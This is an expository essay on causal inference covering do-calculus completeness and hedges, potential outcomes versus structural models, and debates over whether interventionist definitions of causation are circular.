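1. Remove smoking, since we are setting it, and keep the variables that can still influence cancer. These are tar and cancer itself.
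2. Split what is left into districts. Without smoking, the gene no longer links cancer to any other measured variable, so tar and cancer are separate districts. The effect is the sum over m of P(m | do(x)) × P(y | do(m)).
3. Compute each term from the original district that contains it. Tar was a district already. Cancer was in a district with smoking, but once somebody has set the tar, smoking has no influence on cancer, so we can sum P(x, y | do(m)) over smoking and get P(y | do(m)).

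This gives the front-door formula. In larger graphs the last step repeats, because removing one variable may split a district into smaller ones, from which we can then remove more variables. The search is fast because removing arrows never makes it harder to remove another variable, so the algorithm doesn't need to go back and try a different order (Shpitser, 2023, *When does the ID algorithm fail?*).

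### Hedges

If we add an arrow straight from smoking to cancer, tar is no longer the only route. The first two steps work as before, but the third fails. Smoking now influences cancer even when we set the tar, so we can't sum over smoking, and the gene still puts smoking and cancer in the same district.

Shpitser and Pearl call the structure that blocks the algorithm a hedge. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other; here, they are cancer alone and cancer with smoking. In general, a hedge has these features:

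- Hidden causes link all the variables within each group.
- Both groups have the same end variables, which every other variable in the group leads to along arrows.
- The end variables are the outcome itself or lead to it by a path that avoids the treatments.
- The larger group contains at least one treatment, and the smaller group contains none.

Shpitser and Pearl picture the smaller group as a hedge that grows new branches, which the intervention then trims.

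Shpitser and Pearl proved that no method can succeed where the algorithm fails, because every hedge allows two models that produce the same data but different effects. For the bow-arc graph, let X copy a hidden fair coin. In one model, Y is 1 if X differs from the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, Y is always 0. Without intervention, X equals the coin, so Y is 0 in both models. If somebody sets X to 1, Y becomes 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second. In the models for larger hedges, each variable is 1 if an odd number of its direct causes are 1, so the influences again cancel out until an intervention disturbs them.

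The algorithm fails only when there is a hedge, in which case no formula exists. Researchers can also use a hedge to see which variables prevent identification, and *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) uses hedges to look for further measurements that would make an effect identifiable. Measuring tar did this for the effect of smoking on cancer, provided that smoking caused cancer only through tar.

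One published consequence of the theorem, the "hedge criterion" of 2006, was wrong for years. Under this criterion, an effect is not identifiable if there is a hedge for it, or for the effect of only some of the treatments. Shpitser credits Ema Perkovic with bringing a counterexample to his attention. A graph of the same kind might describe an entrance exam. Tutoring affects a pupil's score, the score affects which school she attends, and the school affects her later earnings. Her parents' ambition, which nobody measured, affects both the tutoring and the score, and her ability affects both the score and her earnings.

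The effect of tutoring on earnings is not identifiable, because we can't separate tutoring's influence on the score from ambition's. But if we set both the tutoring and the school, neither the tutoring nor the score influences earnings, so we need only the effect of the school, which we can find by adjusting for the score. The old criterion classifies this joint effect as unidentifiable because there is a hedge for tutoring alone. The corrected criterion uses only hedges for the full set of treatments. The algorithm already handled such cases correctly, so the completeness theorem still holds.

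### Other questions and other data

In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006), Shpitser and Pearl extended the theorem to effects within a group, such as the effect of a drug on survival among patients with a given blood pressure. Their method uses Rule 2 to turn as many observations as possible into actions and then applies the same algorithm. An effect can be identifiable within a group even when it is not identifiable overall. Suppose the drug affects survival only through blood pressure, and something hidden affects both blood pressure and who takes the drug. The drug's overall effect is not identifiable. But among patients whose blood pressure ends up at a given level, the survival rate is the same whichever treatment they had, and we can calculate that rate from the data.

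Other extensions cover cases where researchers have experimental data on variables other than the treatment they are interested in. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) lists results of this kind by Bareinboim and Pearl, Lee and colleagues, and others, and adds a theorem that covers conditional effects and mixtures of experimental and observational data. The do-calculus is complete for all of these problems.

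They had to replace two earlier proofs because those proofs relied on models where some combinations of values never occur. Identification generally requires every combination to have a positive probability. For instance, if every smoker had tar in their lungs, the front-door formula would contain the cancer rate among smokers without tar, which nobody could estimate.

In all the solved problems, each dataset includes every measurable variable that nobody has set. Real data are often patchier, with one survey covering some variables and another covering different ones. In 2023 Kivva and colleagues marked the general problem as open.

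### Three surveys of siblings

Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, prove that the calculus is not complete for patchy data of this kind. They point out that earlier researchers had always proved completeness through a particular algorithm and had never defined it for identification problems in general. They call the calculus complete for a problem if every identifiable effect can be derived using the three rules and the standard steps of probability. They confirm that the earlier theorems hold under this definition, then give a problem for which completeness fails.

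We can tell their example as a story about pairs of siblings. Let X and Z be the education of the first and the second sibling, and W and T their earnings, each either high or low. Family background, which nobody measured, affects both siblings' education. Each sibling's education affects their own earnings, and we assume (unrealistically) that the family affects earnings in no other way:

W ← X ← family → Z → T

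One survey recorded both siblings' education. Another recorded the first sibling's education and the second's earnings, and a third recorded the second's education and the first's earnings. How often do both siblings have high earnings?

Suppose half of all people are high on each variable. Let c be the correlation between X and Z, a that between X and W, and b that between Z and T. With c = 0.2 and a = b = 0.5, the surveys show

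P(X and Z high) = (1 + c)/4 = 0.3

P(X and T high) = (1 + cb)/4 = 0.275

P(Z and W high) = (1 + ca)/4 = 0.275

No survey recorded anyone's education together with their own earnings, but we can work out the connection. Let p be the share of well-educated first siblings with high earnings, and q the share among the less educated. Splitting the third survey by the first sibling's education gives

0.3p + 0.2q = 0.275 (second sibling well educated)

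0.2p + 0.3q = 0.225 (second sibling less educated)

The solution is p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. Applying these shares to the second survey gives

P(W and T high) = 0.275p + 0.225q = 0.2625.

If the siblings' education is unrelated, c = 0 and both equations become 0.25p + 0.25q = 0.25, so p and q could be any pair that adds up to 1, such as 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.9 and 0.1. But the answer is now 0.25p + 0.25q, which is 0.25 for every such pair. Kivva and colleagues prove that even when the equations have many solutions, all of them always give the same answer, so P(W, T) is identifiable.

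The calculus can't derive it. For variables with two values, the permitted steps use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so a derivation would produce a single fraction that is correct in every model. The correlation we want is cab, and the surveys give c, ca and cb. The obvious formula is

cab = (ca × cb)/c = (0.1 × 0.1)/0.2 = 0.05,

but at c = 0 it becomes 0/0, although the right answer is 0.

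No other fraction avoids this problem. Write r for ca and s for cb, and suppose that N/D gives the right correlation, where N and D are polynomials in c, r and s. Whenever c is not zero, N/D = rs/c, and so

rs × D = c × N.

Two polynomials that agree over a range of values agree everywhere, so the two sides are also equal at c = 0, where the right-hand side is zero. Then D must be zero whenever c is, and the formula fails in the case it was supposed to cover.

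The argument is short enough to check by hand, and it depends on the one exceptional case, where c is zero. If we knew that c was not zero, the obvious formula would work, but the proof doesn't show whether the rules could derive it.

### An example without an intervention

The siblings example involves no interventions, since all three surveys and the question are observational. A statistician who knew which variables were independent of which, but nothing about causal graphs, would face the same difficulty. The example is therefore poor evidence that Pearl missed a fourth law about interventions. The calculus lacks an algebraic rule that would let us introduce an unknown, solve for it and use any solution. Kivva and colleagues exclude such steps from their definition, which is reasonable for a calculus that rewrites one expression into another. Someone who allowed them could solve the problem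 in a few lines, as above.

The result does affect problems with interventions, however. Suppose a government gives every first sibling a scholarship, and researchers then carry out the same three surveys. The question is now about the effect of a policy, and the rules fail for the same reason. So a researcher with patchy data can no longer conclude that the data don't determine the answer just because there is no derivation. Kivva and colleagues compare this to the Abel-Ruffini theorem, which shows that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree. The solutions still exist, and mathematicians find them by other methods.

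### The assumptions behind the theorems

Even for complete data, the 2006 theorems cover only what follows from the graph. Shpitser and Pearl place no restriction on the form of the equations, so a researcher who knows something about their form may be able to identify more effects. In the trial where chance decided who was offered a drug, something hidden could affect both who took it and who recovered. Taking the drug and recovering then form a bow-arc graph, and the average effect of the drug on all patients is not identifiable. But if the drug raised everyone's chance of recovery by the same amount, its effect on the compliers would also be its effect on everyone else. A causal graph can't express this assumption, because its arrows show only which variables depend on which.

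The theorems don't guarantee that the graph is right either. With the invented smoking figures, the effect was much larger when the graph left out the gene than when it included it, and the algorithm returns whichever effect follows from the graph it is given. The data fit just as well if we keep the gene and add a hidden cause of both tar and cancer, but the algorithm then returns a hedge instead of an effect.

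*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* starts with only a class of graphs that imply the same independences, rather than a single graph. Some effects are the same in every graph in the class, but others differ. For example, X can affect Y in the chain X → Z → Y but not in Y → Z → X, which belongs to the same class.

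## Whether potential outcomes and structural models are the same theory

The theorems about the do-calculus start from a causal graph, but many economists and statisticians work with potential outcomes without drawing one. In *What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference* (2020), Pearl told the statistician David Hand that the choice between the frameworks makes no logical difference, because "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". The psychologist Keith Markus disagrees. In *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals* (2021), he accepts only that Pearl can express his own theory in Rubin's notation. Markus complains that such a comparison "filters out aspects of the rival theory that do not readily translate", in a passage quoted by Ibeling and Icard.

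### From equations to potential outcomes and back

A structural causal model yields potential outcomes directly. Patient u's potential outcome Y_x(u) is the value Y takes for him when X = x replaces the equation for treatment. The same steps gave the chance that open surgery would have worked for a kidney-stone patient after the other operation failed.

Going from potential outcomes to equations is harder, because Rubin's framework starts with a table of potential outcomes that can contain any values, whereas outcomes computed from equations always obey certain principles. Three of these principles matter here, and Galles and Pearl discussed the last two in 1998. In the formulas, w stands for any other variables that have been set, if any.

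**Effectiveness:** X_x(u) = x. If somebody sets a switch to "on", it is on, whatever happens to the lamp.

**Composition:** if Y_w(u) = y and Z_w(u) = z, then Z_wy(u) = z. Forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Let Y be whether a worker joins a training programme and Z whether she finds a job. If she joins by choice and finds a job, she would also have found one if somebody had made her join. (Statisticians call this simplest case, where w is empty, consistency.)

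**Reversibility** is the condition that if Y_wz(u) = y and Z_wy(u) = z, then Y_w(u) = y. Suppose that Anna and Ben each go to a party if the other goes and stay at home otherwise, and that tonight both go. If somebody kept Ben at home, Anna would stay at home, and if somebody kept Anna at home, Ben would too. Reversibility would then imply that Anna stays at home tonight without any intervention, but she goes. A table of potential outcomes can describe this case, but the equations Y = Z and Z = Y have two solutions and don't determine which one will happen. Ibeling and Icard consider only structural models that have exactly one solution under every intervention.

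Ibeling and Icard assume effectiveness throughout. They prove that a structural model can represent a table if and only if it is possible to extend the table to every variable under every intervention without violating composition or reversibility. Their proof uses a theorem that Joseph Halpern published in 2000. With two variables, the construction is short. Treat the unit u as the background factor, and read the equations off the table:

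Y = Y_z(u)

Z = Z_y(u)

Composition implies that the values Y and Z have when nobody intervenes satisfy both equations, and reversibility implies that no other pair of values does. So the equations have a single solution, which agrees with the table.

The condition about extending the table is needed because the entries a table lists can all obey the principles and the table can still have no structural model. Ibeling and Icard construct such tables for a trial that randomizes the offer of a drug. A few patients would recover if somebody made them take the drug, but not if somebody also intervened to make or withhold the offer. No entry contradicts composition, because the table doesn't list whether these patients would have received the offer if somebody had only made them take the drug. But they either would or wouldn't have received it, and by composition, setting the offer to that value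 should not change whether they recover.

In these tables the usual formula for the effect on compliers gives 0.5, but the trial's results are consistent with any true effect from 0.5 to 0.75. The formula therefore needs an assumption that rules out such patients. Joshua Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had introduced this assumption as a matter of notation. Ibeling and Icard take this as a sign that people who work with potential outcomes often assume something like composition without saying so. Reversibility seems never to have come up in the potential outcomes literature.

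### When composition fails

Suppose a man takes 300 mg of aspirin and his headache goes away, but it would have stayed if somebody had made him take 600 mg. In a table that records only whether he took aspirin, and not how much, he took aspirin and his headache went away, but it would have stayed if somebody had made him take aspirin. Composition fails because the table treats two different doses as the same treatment.

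Ibeling and Icard prove that any table of potential outcomes, however badly it violates the principles, is an abstraction (roughly, a coarser description) of a table that a structural model can represent.

This theorem is weaker than it sounds. To construct the finer table, the proof makes a separate copy of each variable for each intervention. This is always mathematically possible, whether or not the copies correspond to anything real. The aspirin example also requires the finer table to leave out what would have happened if somebody had made the man take 300 mg. By composition, his headache would have gone. If the table included that entry, being made to take aspirin would have two incompatible results, and no coarser table could contain both.

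Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, discusses a real dispute of this kind. If the government forces people into a job programme, they may resent it and get no benefit. Pearl answers that nobody should then accept a model in which the programme helps everyone who joins. VanderWeele prefers to treat consistency as an assumption to check in each study, since researchers who tested a voluntary programme may have no view about a compulsory one.

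Weinberger thinks both sides can describe the resentful workers and disagree only about how much a model should commit its user to. He makes the same reply to Markus, who compared the frameworks one model at a time. A researcher who isn't sure whether two variables have a hidden common cause can leave the question open in Rubin's framework. In Pearl's, she has to draw the hidden cause or omit it, and the graph looks the same whether she believes in the cause or just can't rule it out. Markus considers this a difference in the theories' content, while Weinberger considers it a matter of convenience, because some structural model can describe the situation whether or not the hidden cause exists. Weinberger seems right about what the frameworks can express, but the ability to record doubt is still an advantage for a researcher who is unsure.

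### Two analysts with the same data

Even where the formalisms are equivalent, two people can use them on the same data and get different answers. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives an example about fairness in hiring. With invented numbers, suppose that men have 2 points more work experience than women of equal merit, and that an applicant's score is

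score = experience − 1 point for men + noise.

Mary and Robert want to know how a female applicant's score would have changed if she had been a man. Mary uses a structural model, in which the applicant would have gained 2 points of experience and lost 1 point in the scoring. She gets +1 and concludes that women are at a disadvantage. Robert uses potential outcomes and assumes that they are independent of gender among applicants with equal experience. He compares men and women with the same experience, gets −1, and concludes that men are at a disadvantage.

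De Lara explains that Mary lets experience change along with gender, so she measures the total effect, while Robert holds experience fixed and measures only the direct effect. The two methods generally agree on average effects when the analyst has adjusted for every confounder and the treatment doesn't affect the variables adjusted for. Here the treatment is gender, and it does affect experience. The treatment also affected the adjusted variable in the infection version of the kidney-stone table.

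The example doesn't refute Pearl's claim. If Robert meant the same as Mary by "if she had been a man", his assumption would be false, because a woman with the same experience as a man has more merit in this model. A theorem holds in both frameworks only if its assumptions do too, and De Lara warns that researchers often swap the notations without checking that the assumptions carry over.

The agreement between the frameworks is still some evidence that the formal notion of cause is a good one. When Alonzo Church and Turing defined computation in the 1930s, their definitions looked very different. The proof that both picked out the same functions helped persuade mathematicians that the definitions had captured the informal idea. Neyman's crop yields and Haavelmo's equations also came from separate traditions. However, both frameworks rest on the assumption that we can ask what would happen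 if somebody set a variable. Anyone who thinks this question already presupposes causation will have the same objection to both.

### Graphs with potential outcomes on them

Potential outcomes and graphs can also appear in one diagram. Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced the single-world intervention graph in 2013. To draw one for the kidney-stone patients, split the treatment into two nodes. One is X, the operation that the doctors would choose, which keeps the arrow from stone size. The other is x, the operation that somebody imposes, which keeps the arrow to the outcome. Then relabel the outcome Y_x, because it now responds to x:

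X ← Z → Y_x ← x

D-separation works on this graph as usual. The only path between X and Y_x runs through stone size, so X and Y_x are independent given Z. Statisticians call this condition ignorability, and it is what Robert assumed about experience and gender. The adjustment formula follows:

P(Y_x = y) = Σ_z P(Y_x = y | z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(Y_x = y | x, z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The second line uses ignorability and the third uses consistency. In the infection version, the operation comes before the infection, so the infection also gets a new label, Z_x. No arrow then enters or leaves X, so X is independent of Y_x without any adjustment.

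These graphs are called "single-world" because every potential outcome on them belongs to the same intervention. A patient's outcomes under A and under B never appear together, so the graph implies nothing about how they are related. A structural model with independent background variables implies more. In the kidney-stone model, it implies that, given the size of the stone, the doctors' choice is independent of the patient's two outcomes taken as a pair. No experiment on the treatment could check this, and researchers who only want an average effect don't need to assume it.

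### Which assumptions are easy to state

If the formalisms are so close, researchers can choose between them on practical grounds. In a 2020 review for economists, which Ibeling and Icard quote, Imbens credited work on potential outcomes with offering "guidance to researchers and policy makers for practical implementation". Stephen Morgan and Christopher Winship, who wrote a textbook for social scientists, say that potential outcomes encourage people to consider from the start how effects differ between individuals.

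Pearl compares the choice between the two frameworks to that between Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same straight lines but are not equally good for finding the area of a square. His main complaint is about ignorability. He told Hand that judging whether such a condition is plausible is "beyond anyone's capacity", and that researchers can't use it to work out which variables to adjust for. With a graph, they only have to judge which variables respond directly to which. They can then use d-separation to check whether ignorability holds and to choose the adjustment variables.

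Pearl exaggerates, because ignorability is easy to judge if a coin toss decided who got the treatment. His complaint is much stronger for observational studies. In one of his graphs, adjusting for a confounder opens another path on which that confounder is a collider, and few people would notice this from a statement about independent potential outcomes.

Some assumptions are easier to state without a graph, including one behind Imbens's own work on compliers. That nobody takes the drug only when it is not offered is a short statement about each patient:

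if X₀(u) = 1, then X₁(u) = 1

where the subscript is 1 if the patient receives the offer and 0 if not. An arrow from the offer to the drug shows that the offer can affect who takes it, but not that it never puts anyone off. On the other hand, a graph can show that two variables have no hidden common cause simply by leaving one out. Nobody can express that patient by patient, because it is a claim about probabilities.

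Ibeling and Icard also ask what a researcher assumes by drawing a graph. They translate the graph into two kinds of statement about potential outcomes, one for missing arrows and one for missing hidden causes. For many graphs, including the smoking graph, they prove that these statements, together with the general principles, imply everything that follows from the graph. Whether the same is true of graphs like the tutoring one, where hidden causes link tutoring to the exam score and the score to earnings, but not tutoring to earnings, is an open question.

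Pearl recommends using both notations, with a graph for what researchers assume and potential outcomes for what they want to know.

### Causal inference without counterfactuals

Dawid would give up potential outcomes altogether. He objects that nobody can observe both of a patient's outcomes, so claims about how they are related are untestable. In his decision-theoretic approach, the graph has an extra variable, F, for how each patient's treatment is chosen. For the kidney stones, F can be "A for everyone", "B for everyone" or "doctors choose as usual". The hospital wants to know the success rate when F is "A for everyone".

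The adjustment formula follows as before if F affects neither the sizes of the stones nor how often a given operation succeeds on stones of a given size. The derivation uses no assumption about what would have happened to a particular patient.

Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, takes no side on whether counterfactuals are legitimate. He doubts that causal inference is only about decisions, because many studies are meant to establish a scientifically interesting relationship and influence policy indirectly if at all. But he approves of Dawid's practice of allowing interventions on only some of the variables. The usual derivation of the front-door formula assumes that someone could set the amount of tar in people's lungs. Shpitser derives it using interventions on smoking alone, though he warns that it isn't obvious how to find such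 derivations in general.

His derivation uses a variable from Dawid's approach that records the treatment a person would have chosen if left alone. Experimenters can sometimes measure this variable, which makes some counterfactual claims testable. Suppose that doctors ask each patient whether they intend to take a pill, then toss a coin to decide who gets it. Among patients who meant to refuse the pill, the recovery rate of those who get it shows how often people who refuse it would have recovered with it. In the earlier example with four types of patient, an ordinary trial would show that 75% of all patients recover with the pill. This trial would also show that the rate is 100% among those who meant to refuse it and 50% among those who meant to take it.

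Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, call this kind of procedure counterfactual randomization. They contrast the quantities it can measure with one that no randomized experiment can reveal, the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment but not without it. The earlier example of two mechanisms that no trial could distinguish shows why.

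Dawid's objection is therefore sound for claims about both outcomes of one patient, but it doesn't apply to every question expressed as a counterfactual. His own notation can express the question about patients who meant to refuse the pill. Yang and Bareinboim define two new classes of graphical model for claims that such experiments can test. They point out that stronger assumptions in a graph let researchers answer more questions but are harder to refute.

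## Whether defining causes by interventions is circular

Potential outcomes, structural equations and Dawid's decisions all depend on the idea that somebody could set a variable. But setting a variable means causing it to have a certain value. This is harmless if a hospital only wants to know which operation works better. It matters more for interventionism, the philosophical view that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, because that view uses interventions to explain what a cause is.

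### Woodward's definitions

The philosopher James Woodward gave interventionism its most detailed form in *Making Things Happen* (2003). *Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) sets out the definitions. Relative to a set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables outside the chain stay fixed.

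To intervene on X, we need a further variable, I, whose value causes X to have the value it does. For example, I could be a coin toss that decides who gets a drug. Woodward requires I to meet four conditions:

1. I *causes* X.
2. I acts as a switch for everything else that *causes* X. When I takes certain values, X depends on I alone.
3. I doesn't directly *cause* Y. Nor does it *cause* anything else that *causes* Y, except for things on the route from I through X to Y.
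4. I is statistically independent of anything that *causes* Y by a route that avoids X.

In all four, "cause" means a contributing cause. Woodward therefore defines contributing causes in terms of direct causes, direct causes in terms of interventions, and interventions in terms of contributing causes.

Each condition excludes one way an experiment can mislead. Condition 3 excludes placebo effects, and condition 4 excludes cases where an experimenter looks up the air pressure before setting the barometer's needle. Excluding these cases seems to require mentioning causes.

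Critics who call this circular may mean, first, that Woodward hasn't reduced causes to anything non-causal, the way physicists reduced heat to the motion of particles. Interventionists accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says critics have even understated their case, because the intervention I has to meet several causal conditions besides causing X.

Or they may mean that the definition is empty. A dictionary that defined "buy" as "purchase" and "purchase" as "buy" would not help someone who knew neither word. If a doctor had to know whether a drug causes recovery before she could tell whether her trial was an intervention, Woodward's definition would not help her either.

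### Causes as means for an agent

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to reduce causation to agency. According to their theory, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They also expressed this in probabilities: A causes B if supposing that someone freely brings about A makes B more likely. Freely pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't make a storm more likely, so the needle's fall doesn't cause the storm. Some computer scientists now do the reverse of this reduction and define agents in terms of causal models.

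"Bringing about" sounds like another name for causing. Menzies and Price replied that people learn what it means from their own actions rather than from a definition. From an early age, everyone has the experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, so they know what it is to bring something about before they have any notion of cause. We can then explain the expression by pointing to such cases, much as we explain "red" by pointing to red things.

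The experimenter who looks up the air pressure is a serious problem for this theory, because his settings of the needle predict storms even though he chooses them as freely as anyone could. To exclude him, Menzies and Price would have to add conditions like Woodward's, which use the notion of a cause.

Another objection concerns causes that nobody could bring about. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price answered that the earthquake resembles, in its non-causal features, situations that people can manipulate, such as seismologists' simulations of moving plates. However, small models often mislead, because processes that hardly matter in a laboratory can become important on the scale of a continent. A simulation resembles the earthquake in the right way only if the same causal processes are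 at work in both. Asking instead what would happen if people could move the plates doesn't help much, because that answer would also have to cover causes in the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist. It is unclear what imagining an agent there would involve.

Critics also ask whether there would be any causes in a world without agents. The comparison with colour suggests a reply, since a tomato that nobody sees is still red if it would look red to someone who saw it. Woodward avoids the question because his conditions don't mention people. A landslide can be an intervention on the level of a river if it meets all four conditions. He doesn't require the intervention to be physically possible either. Any real process that moved the moon might also affect the tides in some other way, which would violate condition 3. A passing planet, for example, would also pull on the oceans.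 Woodward thinks it is enough that Newton's theory lets us calculate how moving the moon would change the tides.

Price later replied that Woodward had exaggerated the difference between their views. He conceded that the agency theory lacked some elements Woodward was right to stress, but maintained that its subjective side, properly described, survives the criticism.

In *Causation and the Objectification of Agency*, Schulz (2015) defends the theory as an account of the concept of a cause, leaving aside what causes are in themselves. He describes an agent as a feedback loop that uses energy and information to make unlikely things happen. His model is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. In Schulz's view, when we call friction the cause of an earthquake, we apply part of this scheme to rocks, which can't process feedback.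 This may well explain how people came to have the concept, but it is less convincing as a reduction, because a loop that senses and controls its surroundings already seems to consist of causes and effects.

### What a drug trial takes for granted

Woodward gives up the reduction and answers only the charge of emptiness. To decide whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y, we need causal knowledge, but we don't need to know whether X causes Y. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 patients to decide who gets a new drug. They can check Woodward's conditions, or at least make them likely to hold, as follows:

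| Condition | What the researchers can do |
|---|---|
| 1. The toss affects who takes the drug | Test the patients' blood for it |
| 2. Nothing else affects who takes it | Supervise the doses and keep the drug off the market |
| 3. The toss affects recovery only through the drug | Give the other patients identical-looking pills, and hide the result of each toss from patients and doctors |
| 4. The toss is independent of other causes of recovery | Use a fair coin, and compare the two groups' ages and symptoms |

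None of this requires knowing whether the drug works. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients who get it recover, compared with 500 of the 1,000 who don't. Chance would hardly ever produce so large a difference, so the researchers can conclude that the drug causes recovery. They have reached a new causal conclusion from four causal assumptions and a correlation. The assumptions alone didn't imply that conclusion, because they were also compatible with equal recovery rates.

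Woodward's definition also conflicts with other theories, which an empty definition couldn't do. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause of its death, because watering it would have saved it. Some philosophers hold that a cause must transfer energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity to its effect. In their view the failure wasn't a cause, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

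The definition also distinguishes having a total effect from being a direct cause, which are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, the central bank offsets every inflationary shock, so an intervention on the shock alone doesn't change inflation, and the shock has no total effect. But if a second intervention holds the interest rate fixed, the shock raises inflation by 1 point, so it is a direct cause.

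### Strevens's criticism

The philosopher Michael Strevens pointed out in 2007 that Woodward's answer seems to lead to a regress. The researchers assume that the toss affects who takes the drug. By Woodward's definition, this means some intervention on the toss would change who takes it. To establish that, they would need another variable that meets the four conditions, then another to establish that this one meets them, and so on.

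The regress would be fatal if researchers had to test every causal belief before relying on it. In practice, they start from beliefs they have little reason to doubt, for instance that handing people pills affects whether they swallow them, and test these later if a result looks odd. Scientists improved thermometers in a similar way, by comparing imperfect ones with each other. The experience that Menzies and Price described could explain where a child's first causal beliefs come from, even if it can't define causation.

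Strevens's longer dispute with Woodward was about the phrase "relative to a set of variables". If X can be a cause relative to one set but not another, what causes what seems to depend on which variables are chosen. Woodward replied in 2008 that X is a cause without qualification if it is a contributing cause relative to at least one set. This works only if adding variables never turns a cause into a non-cause.

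Strevens argued that it can. Suppose a careless experimenter wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. The salt hardens their arteries, so the people who drink more water have more heart disease. According to Strevens, the salty food counts as an intervention on water-drinking as long as the set leaves out hardened arteries. Bottled water then counts as a cause of heart disease relative to that set, and so, by Woodward's rule, as a cause without qualification.

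McCain answers that the salty food was not an intervention. Even if the only variables are salty food, water and heart disease, an experimenter could fix how much water people drink, vary how much salty food they eat and see heart disease change. Salty food is therefore a direct cause of heart disease, which violates condition 3.

This is a good answer to the example, but Strevens had a more general argument. If "cause" in the four conditions is relative to a set of variables, whether something is an intervention may depend on the set. If it isn't relative, Woodward has defined causation without qualification in terms of itself, and Strevens doubts that this gets rid of the relativity. McCain concedes that it isn't clear whether it does. Woodward could reasonably accept this circle too, since he never promised to reduce causal facts to non-causal ones. The experimenter's method is bad because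 salt hardens arteries, whichever variables she has listed.

### An operation on equations

Pearl's do(x) is an operation on a model's equations, and a computer can carry it out without using any notion of a cause. Within a model, his definition of a cause isn't circular, because it uses only equations and their solutions.

The principles of effectiveness, composition and reversibility serve as axioms for this operation. Mathematicians treat other basic notions the same way. The axioms of set theory settle how to reason about sets without defining "set". Kolmogorov's axioms for probability require that no probability is negative, that the probability of all possibilities together is 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. They leave open whether a probability is a frequency or a degree of belief, so people who disagree about this can still use the same theorems.

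However, axioms can also hold for things they weren't meant to describe. If we divide the area of each field on a farm by the area of the whole farm, the results satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, although they aren't chances of anything. Similarly, the axioms hold both for the equations of Pearl's circuit and for the rewritten ones, which describe a different circuit. To find out which circuit she has, an engineer must set one variable and see which others change. She must also be sure that her action didn't change the others in some other way, as Woodward's condition 3 requires.

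Pearl's description of an intervention is less helpful for this purpose. He requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these apparently include any mechanism by which X affects Y. If we used this description to define what it is for X to cause Y, the definition would refer to the relation it is meant to define. Woodward wrote his conditions partly to avoid this. They are a useful supplement to Pearl's rules because they specify when something that happens in the world counts as do(x).

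### Whether a definition has to reduce

Carnap didn't require an explication to be reductive. Turing's definition of computation is reductive, but probability is an exact and fruitful concept without having been reduced. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, Woodward presents his account as a contribution to method rather than to metaphysics, and for that purpose the circularity is a minor problem.

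Circularity matters more to philosophers who want to know what makes causal claims true. Some argue that when a statement about what would happen under an intervention is true, something else must make it true, such as a law of nature. For example, biochemistry probably explains why patients would recover if given a certain drug. But it is still an open question whether anyone can describe the biochemistry without relying on further claims about what would happen if things were different.

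Others are still trying to remove the circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* describes Luke Glynn's proposal to keep structural equations but replace Woodward's interventions with Lewis's account of counterfactuals. To decide what would have happened if a patient had taken a drug, Lewis considers a world that matches ours until a small miracle makes the patient take it, and that follows our laws of nature afterwards. He compares worlds by their laws and particular facts, without mentioning causes. In *Reply to Jim Woodward*, Spohn contrasts Woodward's circular definition with his own, which he developed by thinking about single decisions rather than general regularities.

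If a definition of this kind agreed with well-run experiments in every case, Woodward's side would have to admit that a reduction is possible. They would also want to know whether its author had chosen the rules for comparing worlds just to get the right causal answers. Reductionists would have to give up their project if two worlds could agree on every non-causal fact and still differ in what causes what. Philosophers have described such pairs of worlds, but reductionists usually deny that they are possible. The charge of emptiness is easier to test. To support it, a critic would need to show that nobody can check Woodward's conditions in an ordinary drug trial without first knowing whether the drug works.

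## Whether causes depend on the choice of variables

Strevens's bottled-water example raised the worry that what causes what might depend on which variables a researcher lists. McCain could answer it because making people drink more water is clearly different from feeding them salt. Some variables allow no such clear distinction because they are sums or averages of other quantities and can be changed in several ways.

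### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, and who recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets differ in how much they change each.

With invented numbers, suppose that a person's risk score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. There are many ways to raise the total by 10 units:

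| How the total rises by 10 | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| LDL rises by 10 | +20 |
| HDL rises by 10 | −10 |
| Each rises by 5 | +5 |

So "the effect of raising total cholesterol by 10" has no single value. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error.

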